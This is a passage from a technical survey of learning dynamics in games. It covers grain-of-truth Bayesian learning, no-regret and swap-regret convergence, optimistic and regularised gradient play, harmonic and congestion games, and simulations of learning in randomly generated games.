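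Biggar and colleagues also explain why the full conjecture may be hard to prove. A standard proof would treat the unknown rule as a black box, query its next step at a few chosen points and use the answers to find an equilibrium. They model this as a contest between Bob, who asks the questions and has polynomial time, and Alice, who claims to have a convergent rule. Alice answers each question with a tiny step towards actions with above-average payoffs. Bob could have computed that step himself, so he learns nothing from it. Afterwards, Alice can still produce a convergent rule that agrees with all her answers. The rule follows her tiny steps very close to the points Bob asked about, moves straight towards an equilibrium everywhere else, and blends the two in between. If P and PPAD differ, Bob cannot find an equilibrium this way, so a proof of the conjecture would probably have to use details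 of how the rule is computed.

The main argument for the conjecture is that decades of searching have not produced an easily computed rule that always converges. This is some evidence, but researchers mostly looked for natural, reasonably fast rules, and the conjecture also excludes artificial rules that take longer than the age of the universe to converge.

### Rational players who forecast each other

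None of these rules requires players to think ahead. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who do. Each player holds beliefs about the opponents' strategies for the entire repeated game, updates these beliefs by Bayes' rule and chooses a strategy that maximises expected discounted payoff. Kalai and Lehrer proved that play eventually comes close to an equilibrium if the beliefs don't rule out anything that the players' strategies can produce. This condition is met if each player's beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning that they give positive probability, however small, to the strategies the others really use.

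A small weight is enough because of a standard bound on Bayesian forecasts. If a player initially gives the true strategies a weight of 1/1,000, the total expected error of the forecasts over all rounds, measured by relative entropy, is at most ln 1,000, or about 6.9. Each round in which the player forecasts heads with probability 60% when the true probability is 50% adds about 0.02 to this total, so the player makes an error that large in at most about 340 rounds on average, however long the game lasts. Once forecasts are accurate, players who best respond to them are close to equilibrium by definition.

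The players approach an equilibrium of the whole repeated game, in which they can reward and punish past behaviour. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with patient players, that equilibrium could be permanent cooperation, permanent defection or many patterns in between. The theorem leads directly to an equilibrium of the single game only when players care about nothing beyond the current round.

A more serious problem is that reasonable beliefs may not be able to contain a grain of truth at all. Suppose that Row and Column play matching pennies, that neither randomises, and that each gives some weight to the other's true strategy. Both would learn to forecast the next coin almost perfectly, and both would then win almost every round, which is impossible. John Nachbar proved a more general theorem in 1997. In a large class of repeated games, if both players consider a similar and reasonably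 wide range of strategies possible, the best reply to such beliefs falls outside that range, so each player, by optimising, does something the other had thought impossible.

The players could avoid the contradiction by randomising, but a rational player randomises only when exactly indifferent. In 2001 Foster and Young showed how fragile this solution is. They shift the payoffs in matching pennies by small random amounts, and each player knows only the shifts to their own payoffs. Harsanyi's purification redraws such shifts every round, so a player's choices look random to the opponent. Foster and Young draw them once and keep them for the whole game, so exact indifference becomes a coincidence that the players can't count on. Whatever learning rule the players use, their forecasts almost surely remain far from correct in a positive share of rounds. This happens because a player who acts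 on a forecast gives the opponent something new to respond to, and the response makes the forecast wrong.

These results concern cases in which the condition of Kalai and Lehrer's theorem fails, so they don't contradict the theorem. But they suggest that the condition assumes much of what a theory of learning should explain.

Later work has tried to construct beliefs that contain a grain of truth. This is difficult because a player's beliefs have to include the opponent's best reply, which itself depends on the opponent's beliefs about the player. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) handles this circularity with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about the output of programs that can themselves consult the device. When a question would lead to a paradox, the oracle may answer at random. The strategies that a computer could carry out with such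 an oracle include the best replies to beliefs about those same strategies, so players who consider all of them possible have a grain of truth.

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) extends the construction to every game with computable rules and payoffs. If Bayesian players know the game, they converge to an approximate equilibrium by Kalai and Lehrer's theorem. That equilibrium can be mixed, even though the definition of a Bayesian player doesn't require randomising.

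Bayesian players who don't know the game may keep playing badly, because their beliefs can discourage them from trying the actions that would correct those beliefs. Convergence then requires something like Thompson sampling, in which a player repeatedly draws one possible world at random from their beliefs and acts for a while as if it were true. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that two such players won't necessarily cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, because permanent defection is also an equilibrium.

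No real player can follow these strategies exactly, because they are only limit-computable. This means that a program can produce guesses that converge to the right answer but can't in general determine how close they are. The oracle also provides much of what learning was supposed to achieve, because its answers must be consistent with the behaviour of players who rely on them, and this consistency is itself an equilibrium condition.

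## Proofs that some learning rules do converge

The impossibility proofs concern rules that must reach a Nash equilibrium in every game. Simple rules can succeed if the goal is weaker or the class of games is narrower. If all players use no-regret rules, the joint frequencies of their play approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria, and in two-player zero-sum games the players' time-averaged strategies also approach a Nash equilibrium.

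The proof for zero-sum games takes a few lines. Let $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ be the players' average strategies, let $u(x,y)$ be Row's expected payoff, and let $\bar u$ be what Row earned per round. Suppose neither player's average regret exceeds *ε*. Had Row used a fixed strategy *x* throughout, Row would have averaged $u(x,\bar y)$, because payoffs are linear in Column's mix. Low regret for Row therefore gives the first inequality below. Column loses whatever Row wins, so low regret for Column gives the second:

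$$\max_x u(x,\bar y) \le \bar u + \varepsilon, \qquad \min_y u(\bar x,y) \ge \bar u - \varepsilon.$$

The payoff $u(\bar x,\bar y)$ is between the minimum and the maximum, so it is within *ε* of $\bar u$. Neither player can then gain more than 2*ε* by deviating from the average strategies. *A Proof that Coarse Correlated Equilibrium Implies Nash Equilibrium* (2023) gives the same bound for approximate coarse correlated equilibria.

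In general-sum games, the argument fails because low regret for Column no longer limits what Row earns. Both players may gain from coordination that their separate average strategies don't capture. In Shapley's game, for example, both players earned more under fictitious play than they would at the Nash equilibrium. Regret compares a player's actual payoff with what a fixed action would have earned, so when coordination raises actual payoffs, regret can be low even if the average strategies are not an equilibrium.

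### A coarse correlated equilibrium that makes no sense

Suppose two friends repeatedly choose between a concert and a film. Each gets 1 if they meet and 0 if they don't. Each may also burn a coin, which only lowers their own payoff by 0.1. They go to the concert in odd rounds and the film in even rounds, and both burn a coin every round.

Each friend earns 0.9 a round. Always going to the concert, or always going to the film, without burning a coin would earn only 0.5, because the other friend is at each half the time. Average regret is therefore −0.4, and the joint frequencies form a coarse correlated equilibrium. Yet every action they use is strictly dominated, meaning another action pays more whatever the other friend does. Viossat and Zapechelnyuk (2012), in *No-regret Dynamics and Fictitious Play*, showed that coarse correlated equilibria can consist entirely of such actions. *The equivalence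 of dynamic and strategic stability under regularized learning in games* (2023) cites their example as a case in which players always have negative regret but use only dominated actions.

Whether learners end up burning coins depends on their learning rule. Going to the concert without burning a coin has a payoff 0.1 higher each round than going and burning one. Under multiplicative weights with a learning rate of 0.1, after 1,000 rounds a player going to the concert is about 22,000 times as likely to keep the coin as to burn it. Multiplicative weights is a "mean-based" rule, which means it rarely uses actions whose past payoffs are clearly below the best. *Auctions Between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (2021) proves that when two players use such rules, the limits of their play exclude even weakly dominated actions, where dominance is judged against the actions the opponent still uses.

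But Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026), in *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*, construct uncoupled no-regret rules that converge to strictly dominated play. This could happen if the friends each followed their script for two rounds, continued as long as their regret was negative, and switched to multiplicative weights if it stopped being negative. Each would have low regret against any opponent, but together they would burn coins forever. Knowing that players have low regret is therefore much less informative than knowing which rule they use.

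Viossat and Zapechelnyuk link regret matching to continuous-time fictitious play. Under regret matching, a player chooses each action with probability proportional to its regret, ignoring actions with negative regret. If the largest regret is *ε*, the best action against the opponent's past play would have earned *ε* more than the player's actual average. Any action the player chooses would also have earned more than that average, so it is within *ε* of a best reply to the opponent's past frequencies. As *ε* shrinks, regret matching behaves more and more like a slightly disturbed version of fictitious play. In two-player games, Viossat and Zapechelnyuk use this link to recover known convergence results and to describe what happens when play does not converge, as in Shapley's game.

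### Correlated equilibrium from swap regret

Low swap regret would stop the friends from burning coins, since replacing "concert and burn" with "concert" gains 0.1 each time. More generally, *Regret Minimization in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2013) notes that correlated equilibria exclude strictly dominated actions, while coarse correlated equilibria may include them. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra in 1997, and Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell in 2000, proved that simple learning rules make the joint frequencies of play converge to the set of correlated equilibria. In Hart and Mas-Colell's rule, players usually repeat their last action. They switch to another action with probability proportional to how much they would have gained by playing it every time they played the current one.

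Hartline explains a later method, due to Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour, that turns any no-regret rule into one with low swap regret. The player runs one copy of the rule for each action. Suppose there are two actions, A and B. Copy A recommends A with probability 70% and copy B recommends it with probability 20%. The player looks for a probability *a* of playing A that equals the probability of A after following copy A with probability *a* and copy B otherwise:

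$$a = 0.7a + 0.2(1-a),$$

which gives *a* = 40%. The player then plays A exactly as often as they consult copy A, so copy A's low regret means that replacing A with B throughout would not have helped much. With *k* actions, the basic bound on regret grows by a factor of *k*, and a better-tuned version reduces this to √*k*.

Day-to-day play can be chaotic even when swap regret is very low. Piliouras and colleagues prove that this can happen in very small games while total swap regret stays bounded, so that average swap regret shrinks like 1/*t*.

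### Optimistic updating

In matching pennies with payoffs of ±1, let *x* and *y* again be the deviations of the players' probabilities of heads from one half. Plain gradient play with an effective step of 0.1 multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium by 1.01 a round, because each player responds to a strategy that the other is about to change. Suppose instead that each could respond to the other's next strategy:

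$$x' = x + 0.1y', \qquad y' = y - 0.1x'.$$

Then *x* = *x*′ − 0.1*y*′ and *y* = *y*′ + 0.1*x*′. Squaring and adding gives $x^2+y^2 = 1.01(x'^2+y'^2)$, so each round divides the squared distance by 1.01 instead of multiplying it.

Players can't see the next strategy, but they can guess. An optimistic player assumes that the next payoff will resemble the last one, counts the latest payoff twice, and takes the extra copy back one round later. For gradient play this gives

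$$x_{t+1} = x_t + 0.1(2y_t - y_{t-1}), \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t - 0.1(2x_t - x_{t-1}).$$

In one round *y* changes by about −0.1*x* and *x* by about 0.1*y*. Substituting these changes gives

$$x_{t+1} \approx 0.99x_t + 0.1y_t, \qquad y_{t+1} \approx 0.99y_t - 0.1x_t.$$

The cross terms cancel as before, and the squared distance is multiplied by about 0.99² + 0.1² = 0.9901. For the exact figure, write $z = x + iy$, so that $z_{t+1} = (1-0.2i)z_t + 0.1i\,z_{t-1}$. Solutions of the form $\lambda^t$ require

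$$\lambda = \tfrac12\left(1 - 0.2i \pm \sqrt{0.96}\right).$$

The two values of $|\lambda|^2$ are 0.9899 and 0.0101. The part of the solution with the smaller value becomes negligible within a few rounds, and after that the squared distance shrinks by about 1% a round. If Row starts at 60% heads and Column at 50%, the pair gets about 27% closer to equilibrium on every lap, whereas under plain play it gets 37% further away. It comes within one percentage point of equilibrium after about 455 rounds.

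The same calculation shows that the optimistic rule also spirals outward if the effective step exceeds about 0.58. Players who don't know the scale of the payoffs may not know which step is safe. Li and Huang (2026), in *Why Last-Iterate Scale-Invariant Regret Matching Converges Linearly?*, study a form of regret matching that sets its own step by dividing accumulated regrets by their overall size. They prove that this size stops growing, so the step settles too, and that day-to-day play converges to a single equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game. Near a unique equilibrium, the error shrinks by a constant factor per round if the final step is small enough. They could determine the limit numerically in 184 of 216 random games, and this condition held in all 184.

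In the extragradient method, a close relative of optimism, players take a trial step, see what the payoffs would be there, and use those payoffs to take the real step from where they started. In the example, this multiplies the squared distance to equilibrium by exactly 0.9901 each round. Fasoulakis, Markakis and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics*, analyse a version in which the trial step is almost a full best reply and the real step is small. In zero-sum games with a unique equilibrium, the error shrinks by a constant factor per round, but that factor depends on the payoffs and can be very close to 1. The best guarantee that doesn't depend on the payoffs is an error proportional to $1/\sqrt t$ after $t$ rounds, which other researchers proved for gradient methods in 2022. Whether a constant factor can depend only on the number of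 actions is still open.

### Regularisation

Another way to stop the spiral is to penalise players for moving away from a reference strategy. In the example, suppose each player also moves 2% of the way back to the reference in every round. If Row's reference is 0.1 above one half and Column's is exactly one half, plain gradient play becomes

$$x' = x + 0.1y - 0.02(x - 0.1), \qquad y' = y - 0.1x - 0.02y.$$

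Each round multiplies the squared distance from this system's resting point by 0.98² + 0.1² = 0.9704, so play converges. The limit is *x* ≈ 0.004 and *y* ≈ −0.019, which is the equilibrium of the penalised game. It is about a fifth as far from the true equilibrium at zero as the reference was.

The players can make that point their new reference and repeat the process. Each stage brings them about five times closer to the equilibrium, so after three stages they are within 0.1 percentage points of it. A stronger pull makes each stage faster, but the stage then ends nearer the old reference. Li and Huang note that the regularised methods they compare have constant-factor guarantees only for the penalised game, with slower or unspecified rates for the original one. Some game-playing programs use this idea of updating the reference at a much larger scale.

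### Beyond zero-sum games

Optimistic learning rules also converge in harmonic games, a class that includes every two-player zero-sum game with a fully mixed equilibrium. A game is harmonic if one can give each action a positive weight so that, at every outcome, the weighted gains and losses from all single-player switches sum to zero. The lopsided matching pennies game qualifies if Column's tails has weight 3 and the other three actions have weight 1. At heads-heads, for example, Row would lose 3 by switching to tails, with weight 1, and Column would gain 1 by switching to tails, with weight 3, so the two cancel. Each player's weights are also proportional to their equilibrium probabilities, which are one to one for Row and one to three for Column.

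Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games*, prove that optimistic versions of follow the regularised leader converge in harmonic games with any number of players, under a mild extra condition. For a small step size *η*, their error bound is multiplied by $e^{-\gamma\eta^2}$ each round, where *γ* depends on the game. The factor of 0.99 in matching pennies depends on the step size in the same way. They also show that the plain versions move away from equilibrium when payoffs come from separate interactions between pairs of players.

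Shapley's game is not harmonic. At an outcome where both players get nothing, each could gain by switching and no switch would lower anyone's payoff, so the gains can't cancel. In Jordan's three-player game, the gains also fail to cancel when all three players choose the same action, so it isn't harmonic either. For two-player games in general, *Optimistic Mirror Descent Either Converges to Nash or to Strong Coarse Correlated* (2022) shows that a rule related to optimistic gradient play either reaches a Nash equilibrium or leads the joint frequencies to a strong coarse correlated equilibrium, in which a player would do strictly worse by always playing any single action. The paper argues that this makes such outcomes more self-enforcing and so more likely. But the coin-burning friends are also in a strong coarse correlated equilibrium, so reaching one is not very reassuring.

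### Which mixed equilibria players can learn

In October 2025, So and Ma asked which mixed equilibria ordinary self-interested learning can reach. The payoff from each of a player's actions doesn't depend on that player's own mix, which is also why follow-the-regularised-leader rules preserve volume. As a result, the growth rates of small deviations from equilibrium sum to zero. If deviations shrink in one direction, they grow in another, so a mixed equilibrium can be stable only if play circles it.

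So and Ma define an equilibrium as uniformly stable if play still circles it when players respond more strongly to some payoff differences than to others. If this holds throughout a neighbourhood of the equilibrium, no nearby joint change of strategies makes every player better off, ignoring the parts of each player's payoff that the player can't influence. They describe such equilibria as collectively rational.

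For these equilibria, they prove convergence when players move a small fraction of the way towards a smoothed best reply in each round. The smoothing turns the circles into inward spirals, much as regularisation does, but also shifts the point where play settles. To get closer to the exact equilibrium, players need less smoothing and smaller steps, and the error is then of order $t^{-1/2}$ if they start close enough. If an equilibrium isn't uniformly stable, at least one version of smoothed best reply fails to settle near it, however small the steps.

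When two drivers choose between two roads, both can do better by failing to learn the mixed equilibrium. Suppose each driver's cost is the number of drivers on their road. If one driver takes the first road with probability 1/2 + *x* and the other with probability 1/2 + *y*, each has an expected cost of 1.5 + 2*xy*. The cost is 1.5 at the mixed equilibrium, where *x* = *y* = 0, and lower if the drivers lean towards different roads. Learning pushes them apart until each has a road to themselves at a cost of 1.

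An equilibrium can be "collectively rational" in this sense even when both players would get more by playing differently. The equilibrium of the lopsided matching pennies game is uniformly stable and gives Row 0.75 and Column 0.5. If Row always played heads and Column played heads 40% of the time, they would get 1.2 and 0.6. This is consistent with the theorem because a player who keeps to the equilibrium mix gets more when the other plays heads more often, and gains of this kind don't count under the definition.

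Some learning rules can still make drivers learn the mixed equilibrium. Michou, Kontalexi and Fotakis (2026), in *Last-Iterate Equilibrium Learning in Symmetric Congestion Games under Semi-Bandit Feedback*, study games in which all players choose from the same sets of resources, such as routes made up of roads, and each resource costs more as more players use it. Their rule adds a penalty for differing from the average player. In the two-road example, a large enough penalty cancels the drivers' tendency to settle on different roads, and both end up at the worse cost of 1.5. Players can estimate the average from how crowded their own roads are, so they don't need to communicate. But a driver who only wants a shorter trip has no reason to adopt the penalty.

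### What players need to see

Most of the results on optimism assume that each player sees what every action would earn against the other players' exact mixed strategies. When players respond to sampled actions instead, rules with optimal regret can't settle in games like matching pennies, because the rules react to chance fluctuations in the samples. Newer rules avoid this by changing strategies slowly.

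A 2025 method from Cai and co-authors turns a rule whose averages converge into one whose day-to-day play converges. Each player runs the original rule internally but plays the running average of its outputs. The internal rule requires the payoffs its actions would earn against the opponent's latest internal strategy. The player never faces that strategy, but can work out these payoffs from two successive averages. If the opponent's average is 50% heads over nine phases and 52% over ten, the tenth internal strategy was 10 × 52% − 9 × 50% = 70% heads. Because payoffs are linear in the opponent's strategy, the same subtraction works on estimated payoffs, even if the player never sees the strategy itself.

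The subtraction also magnifies estimation errors, so each phase has to last longer than the one before. *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with Õ(T^{-1/4}) Last-Iterate Convergence in Bilinear Saddle-Point Problems* (Maiti, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to players who choose from a continuous range of options. Apart from a logarithmic factor, phase *t* lasts $t^3$ rounds, so *t* phases take about $t^4$ rounds. The error after *t* phases is of order 1/*t*, so after *T* rounds it is about $T^{-1/4}$.

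For ordinary two-player zero-sum games in which players see only their own payoffs, successive papers improved the convergence rate from $t^{-1/8}$ in 2023 to $t^{-1/5}$ in 2025 and $t^{-1/4}$ in 2026. According to Maiti and colleagues, Fiegel and co-authors proved that no rule can converge faster than $t^{-1/3}$ in this setting. When players also see each other's actions, *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* (Zhang, 2026) achieves a faster rate of $t^{-1/2}$, which is the best possible up to logarithmic factors.

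The table compares the rates, leaving out logarithmic factors and constants. The error is how much players could gain by deviating, except in harmonic games, where it measures distance from equilibrium.

| Game | What each player sees | Error after *t* rounds | Rounds needed to halve the error | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-player zero-sum | Payoffs of all actions against the opponent's exact mix | $t^{-1/2}$ for any payoffs | 4 times as many | Fasoulakis and colleagues, citing earlier work |
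| Two-player zero-sum | Own payoff only | $t^{-1/4}$ | 16 times as many | Zhang, citing earlier work |
| Two-player zero-sum | Own payoff and opponent's action | $t^{-1/2}$ | 4 times as many | Zhang |
| Zero-sum with continuous options | Own payoff only | $t^{-1/4}$ | 16 times as many | Maiti and colleagues |
| Harmonic | Payoffs of all actions against the others' exact mixes | Shrinks by a constant factor a round | A fixed number more | Lazarsfeld and colleagues |
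| Symmetric congestion | Cost and crowding of the resources used | $t^{-1/3}$ on average | 8 times as many | Michou and colleagues |
| Games with a locally uniformly stable mixed equilibrium | Payoffs of all actions against the others' exact mixes | $t^{-1/2}$ from nearby starts | 4 times as many | So and Ma |

### How far the proofs apply to real agents

The zero-sum theorem about time averages places the fewest restrictions on the players of any of these results. The two players can use different no-regret rules, and each keeps low regret whatever the other does. Most of the theorems about day-to-day play require every player to run the prescribed rule. In Zhang's algorithm, each player uses the shared history to reconstruct the opponent's internal strategy, which works only if the opponent is running the same algorithm. Fasoulakis and colleagues prove that their rule is not a no-regret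 rule, so a player who uses it has no general protection against an opponent who doesn't.

Low regret gives a learner only limited protection against manipulation. Hartline describes a game in which a player who knows that the opponent uses a mean-based rule can earn close to 1 a round by playing one action for the first half of the game and another for the second. The same player would earn at most zero by committing to any fixed mix against an opponent who plays best replies. The learner responds too late because its past totals are out of date after the switch. A rule with low swap regret prevents this kind of manipulation in the long run because it keeps separate records for each action it uses.

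Real agents may also react too strongly for the proofs to apply. Piliouras and colleagues point out that, for traffic-like games with very many small players, the usual convergence guarantees assume a learning rate scaled down to allow for the worst possible congestion. They prove that standard learning rules can become chaotic with larger steps, such as drivers might take in response to the delays they experience.

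The constants omitted from the rates can be enormous. Zhang's algorithm works in phases, and the first is meant to halve the bound on the players' combined gain from deviating, from 2 to 1. With two actions per player and a 95% guarantee, this phase lasts at least 4.8 million rounds under the published settings. Zhang chose the constants to make the proof work, and smaller ones might do well in practice, but the theorem gives no useful guarantee for a few hundred rounds of play.

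## Simulations of learning in randomly generated games

The proofs cover whole classes of games, or single games built to make learning fail. They don't show how often learning fails in games not chosen for their properties. One way to measure this is to draw many games at random, run the same learning rules on all of them and count the failures. The ecologist Robert May took the same approach to ecosystems in the 1970s. He found that randomly generated ecosystems became less stable as they grew, although many large ecosystems have lasted a very long time. His random ecosystems served as a null model, a baseline for comparison, and ecologists have tried ever since to work out how real ecosystems differ from it.

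In *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games*, Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer (2019) apply the method to two-player games. For each outcome, they draw a pair of payoffs from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. A parameter *Γ* sets the correlation between the two payoffs. At *Γ* = −1 the game is zero-sum, at 0 the players' payoffs are unrelated, and at positive values an outcome good for one player tends to be good for the other. The payoffs stay fixed while the players learn.

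### Six learning rules

Pangallo and colleagues chose six rules that biologists use or that have some support from experiments with people. Two of them, fictitious play and the replicator dynamic, also appear in the proofs. In reinforcement learning, players raise the probability of actions that gave higher payoffs than they had learned to expect. In experience-weighted attraction (EWA), which Colin Camerer and Teck-Hua Ho designed to fit experimental data, players score each action by its past payoffs and play high-scoring actions more often. With the settings in these simulations, EWA amounts to multiplicative weights in which old scores lose 18% of their value every round. In a noisy version of EWA, players see one action sampled from the opponent's mix each round instead of the mix itself. In level-k learning, each player assumes that the opponent uses EWA, predicts the opponent's next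 mix and responds to it. Pangallo and colleagues left out regret matching because there was no evidence that people in experiments use it.

For five of the rules, a run counts as convergent only if day-to-day play settles. For fictitious play, only the time average has to converge.

### A measure based on best-reply cycles

The study compares the failure rates with a number that anyone can calculate from the payoff table. Suppose two players take turns, and each plays a best reply to the other's last action. If there are no ties, they end up either at a pure equilibrium or in a best-reply cycle. Here are the best replies in a four-by-four example from the paper:

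| Opponent's action | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row's best reply | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Column's best reply | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

If Row plays 1, Column replies with 2, Row with 2, Column with 1 and Row with 1 again, which completes a cycle of four outcomes. If both play 3, neither wants to move, so this is a pure equilibrium. Let *C* be the number of actions each player has on cycles, and *E* the number of pure equilibria. The measure is

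$$F = \frac{C}{C+E},$$

which is 2/(2 + 1) = 2/3 in this game.

*F* estimates how often best-reply play gets stuck in a cycle. In the example, either player can move first and can face any of four actions, so there are eight ways to start. Five lead to the cycle and three to the equilibrium, so the true figure is 5/8. *F* differs slightly from this because of action 4, which belongs to neither the cycle nor the equilibrium but leads Column into the cycle and Row to the equilibrium. The average of the true figure over all four-by-four games with one cycle of this length and one pure equilibrium is exactly 2/3.

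We can calculate how common such games are by the same kind of counting. When each player has four actions, there are $4^8$ = 65,536 arrangements of best replies, all equally likely if payoffs are uncorrelated. There are 72 ways to place a cycle of four outcomes, then 4 ways to place a pure equilibrium among the remaining actions, and 15 ways to fill in the last two best replies without creating a second equilibrium. Multiplying these gives 4,320 arrangements, or about 7% of the total.

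### How well the measure predicts failure

In their main test, Pangallo and colleagues ran every rule from 100 random starting points in each of 1,000 games with 20 actions per player and uncorrelated payoffs. They grouped games with the same numbers of pure equilibria and of cycles of each length, then compared *F* with each group's average failure rate. The weighted *R*², which would be 1 for a perfect linear fit, was 0.78 for fictitious play and about 0.84 for the other five rules.

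This is a close fit for a measure that ignores the size of the payoffs and has no parameters to adjust. But the fit is to group averages, and outcomes in single games are harder to predict. On average, convergence under one learning rule coincided with convergence under another only about 60% of the time.

The measure errs in both directions. When a game had one pure equilibrium and no best-reply cycle, *F* was zero, but learning typically failed about 35% of the time. With two pure equilibria, it failed about 20% of the time. One cause is that players can cycle through replies that are better than their current strategy without being the best. In one three-by-three game, the replicator dynamic reached a point where Row's payoff was 0.25. Switching to action 3 would have raised it to 1.60, and switching to action 1 only to 0.29. But Row's probability of playing action 3 had fallen to around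 $10^{-53}$, so action 1 took over long before action 3 could recover, and play followed a cycle that is not a best-reply cycle.

In the other direction, *F* overestimates failure when players reach a mixed equilibrium, because turn-by-turn best replies can only stop at a pure one. Fictitious play reached mixed equilibria 32% of the time and reinforcement learning 21%, while the replicator dynamic never did. Fictitious play usually converged when the cycle had four outcomes and failed when it was longer, as the theorems about cycle length suggest.

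### More actions and more conflict

Cycles are rare when two players have two actions each and uncorrelated payoffs. Only 2 of the 16 possible arrangements of best replies form a cycle, and both are versions of matching pennies. Cycles are more common when the players' interests conflict. A two-by-two zero-sum game has a cycle exactly when Row's two highest payoffs are diagonally opposite each other. The second-highest payoff is equally likely to be in any of the three cells not holding the highest, so the chance of a cycle is one in three.

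Adding actions has a much stronger effect. In a random zero-sum game with *N* actions each, the probability of a pure equilibrium is $(N!)^2/(2N-1)!$, which is 2/3 for two actions but only about 1 in 9,200 for ten. At *Γ* = −0.7, where the conflict is not total, Pangallo and colleagues still found best-reply cycles in 97.3% of games with ten actions. Learning failed in roughly 70% of runs with four actions and in nearly all of them with eight. When *Γ* was clearly positive, learning almost always converged, regardless of the number of actions.

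Fictitious play was again the exception and often converged in large, competitive games, which is unsurprising given Robinson's theorem about its time average in zero-sum games. If the study had judged the other rules by their time averages, some would probably have done better in these games too. The high failure rates in competitive games are therefore much stronger evidence about day-to-day play than about long-run frequencies.

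When payoffs are uncorrelated, each of the $N^2$ outcomes is a pure equilibrium with probability $1/N^2$. A game therefore has one pure equilibrium on average, and the chance of having none approaches 1/*e*, or about 37%, as *N* grows. With 30 actions, 36% of games have no pure equilibrium, 48% have both a pure equilibrium and a cycle, and 16% have no cycle. The average value of *F* is 0.70.

The classes of games for which theorists have proved convergence are therefore unusual among large random games, and for some classes, convergence can fail in games that only roughly fit. In a potential game, such as a standard model of traffic, a single function of the outcome rises whenever any player switches to a better action, so best replies can't cycle. Pangallo and colleagues mixed random games with potential games, with a parameter running from 0 for a random game to 1 for an exact potential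 game. At 0.8, the average of *F* was 0.05 with three actions but 0.35 with fifty. A game that only roughly resembles a potential game may have many cycles if the players have many options.

### From regular cycles to chaos

When learning doesn't converge, how players behave also depends on the size of the game. In 2013 Tobias Galla and Doyne Farmer ran EWA on random games with many actions. When payoffs were negatively correlated and players had long memories, play either settled into loops, called limit cycles, or showed high-dimensional chaos, in which strategies vary irregularly in many independent ways, so play looks essentially random. In *A taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 × 2 games* (2017), Pangallo, Sanders and colleagues describe these results and look for the causes of instability in the smallest games, where they can work out when EWA converges.

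Take matching pennies where the loser pays the winner *s*, and let *x* and *y* be half the log-odds of heads for Row and Column. EWA has a memory loss *α* and a sensitivity to payoffs *β*. Close to the equilibrium, play follows

$$x' = (1-\alpha)x + \beta s\,y, \qquad y' = (1-\alpha)y - \beta s\,x.$$

Forgetting pulls both players back towards an even mix, much like the penalty in regularised gradient play. Each round multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium by $(1-\alpha)^2 + \beta^2 s^2$. With *α* = *β* = 0.8, raising the stakes *s* from 1 to 1.25 increases this factor from 0.68 to 1.04, so play cycles instead of converging.

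EWA usually converges in other two-by-two games. Players who respond strongly to payoffs settle close to a pure equilibrium whenever there is one. Players who forget quickly, or who barely respond to payoffs, settle near an even mix in any game, so EWA can converge to a point far from any Nash equilibrium.

Chaos can occur even when each player has only two actions. In one zero-sum example, Row pays Column 11.8 if both choose their first action, 1.8 if both choose their second, and nothing otherwise. As *α* or *β* varies, play switches between limit cycles and chaos. This chaos is low-dimensional and looks like an uneven cycle, so an alert opponent might learn to exploit it. The high-dimensional chaos of larger games is much harder to exploit. Instability is less common in two-by-two games than in larger ones, because most two-by-two games have a single pure equilibrium that the players can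 find by discarding inferior actions, even when payoffs are strongly opposed.

### The order in which players move

With more than two players, the order in which they move can determine whether they reach an equilibrium. Suppose Row and Column play matching pennies while a third player watches and can ring a bell. The third player wants to ring it only if both coins show heads. While the bell rings, Row and Column each prefer heads, whatever the other does. The game therefore has a pure equilibrium in which both coins show heads and the bell rings.

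Suppose the bell starts silent and the players take turns in the order Row, Column, bell-ringer, each playing a best reply. Row matches Column's coin, Column switches to avoid the match, and the bell-ringer sees two different coins and does nothing. This repeats forever because Column always moves between Row and the bell-ringer. If the next player to move is instead drawn at random, then whenever both coins show heads, the bell-ringer has an even chance of moving before Column. Eventually the bell rings, and the players stay at the equilibrium.

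Heinrich, Jang and colleagues (2022), in *Best-Response Dynamics, Playing Sequences, and Convergence to Equilibrium in Random Games*, show that this effect is extreme in large random games with uncorrelated payoffs. With a fixed order and *n* > 2 players who have two actions each, the probability that best replies lead to a pure equilibrium is at most

$$\frac{6n\sqrt{\ln q}}{\sqrt{q}}, \qquad q = 2^{\,n-1}.$$

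For 30 players, this is about 3.5%. With a random order, the players reach a pure equilibrium in almost every large game that has one, and about 63% of large games do. Amiet and co-authors proved this in 2021 for two actions per player. For more actions it is a conjecture, but Heinrich and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations, even in fairly small games.

They also tried schedules that repeat a partly random sequence of players. With a longer random part, three players reached an equilibrium more often but took longer to do so.

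With two players, the order of play makes no difference. A player drawn twice in a row has nothing to change the second time, so play passes through the same outcomes as when the players alternate. If each has *m* actions, the probability of reaching a pure equilibrium is about $\sqrt{\pi/m}$ when *m* is large. For 30 actions this gives 32%, close to the 30% implied by the average *F* of 0.70.

### Why large games have ways out of their cycles

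Johnston, Savery and colleagues (2023), in *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics*, explain why some randomness in who moves helps so much. They call a game connected if it has a pure equilibrium and every pure equilibrium can be reached by best replies from any outcome that isn't one. They prove that when there are many more players than actions per player, almost every game with a pure equilibrium and no ties is connected. The share of exceptions shrinks exponentially with the number of players. Games without best-reply cycles also become extremely rare, so a typical large game with a pure equilibrium has many cycles but also has paths that lead from them to equilibrium.

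Players can find these ways out with a very simple uncoupled rule. In each round, every player independently plays a best reply to the last round with some fixed probability and otherwise repeats their previous action. Any path of best replies has some chance of occurring, because one player might move while the others stay put. In a connected game, the players therefore reach a pure equilibrium with probability one and remain there.

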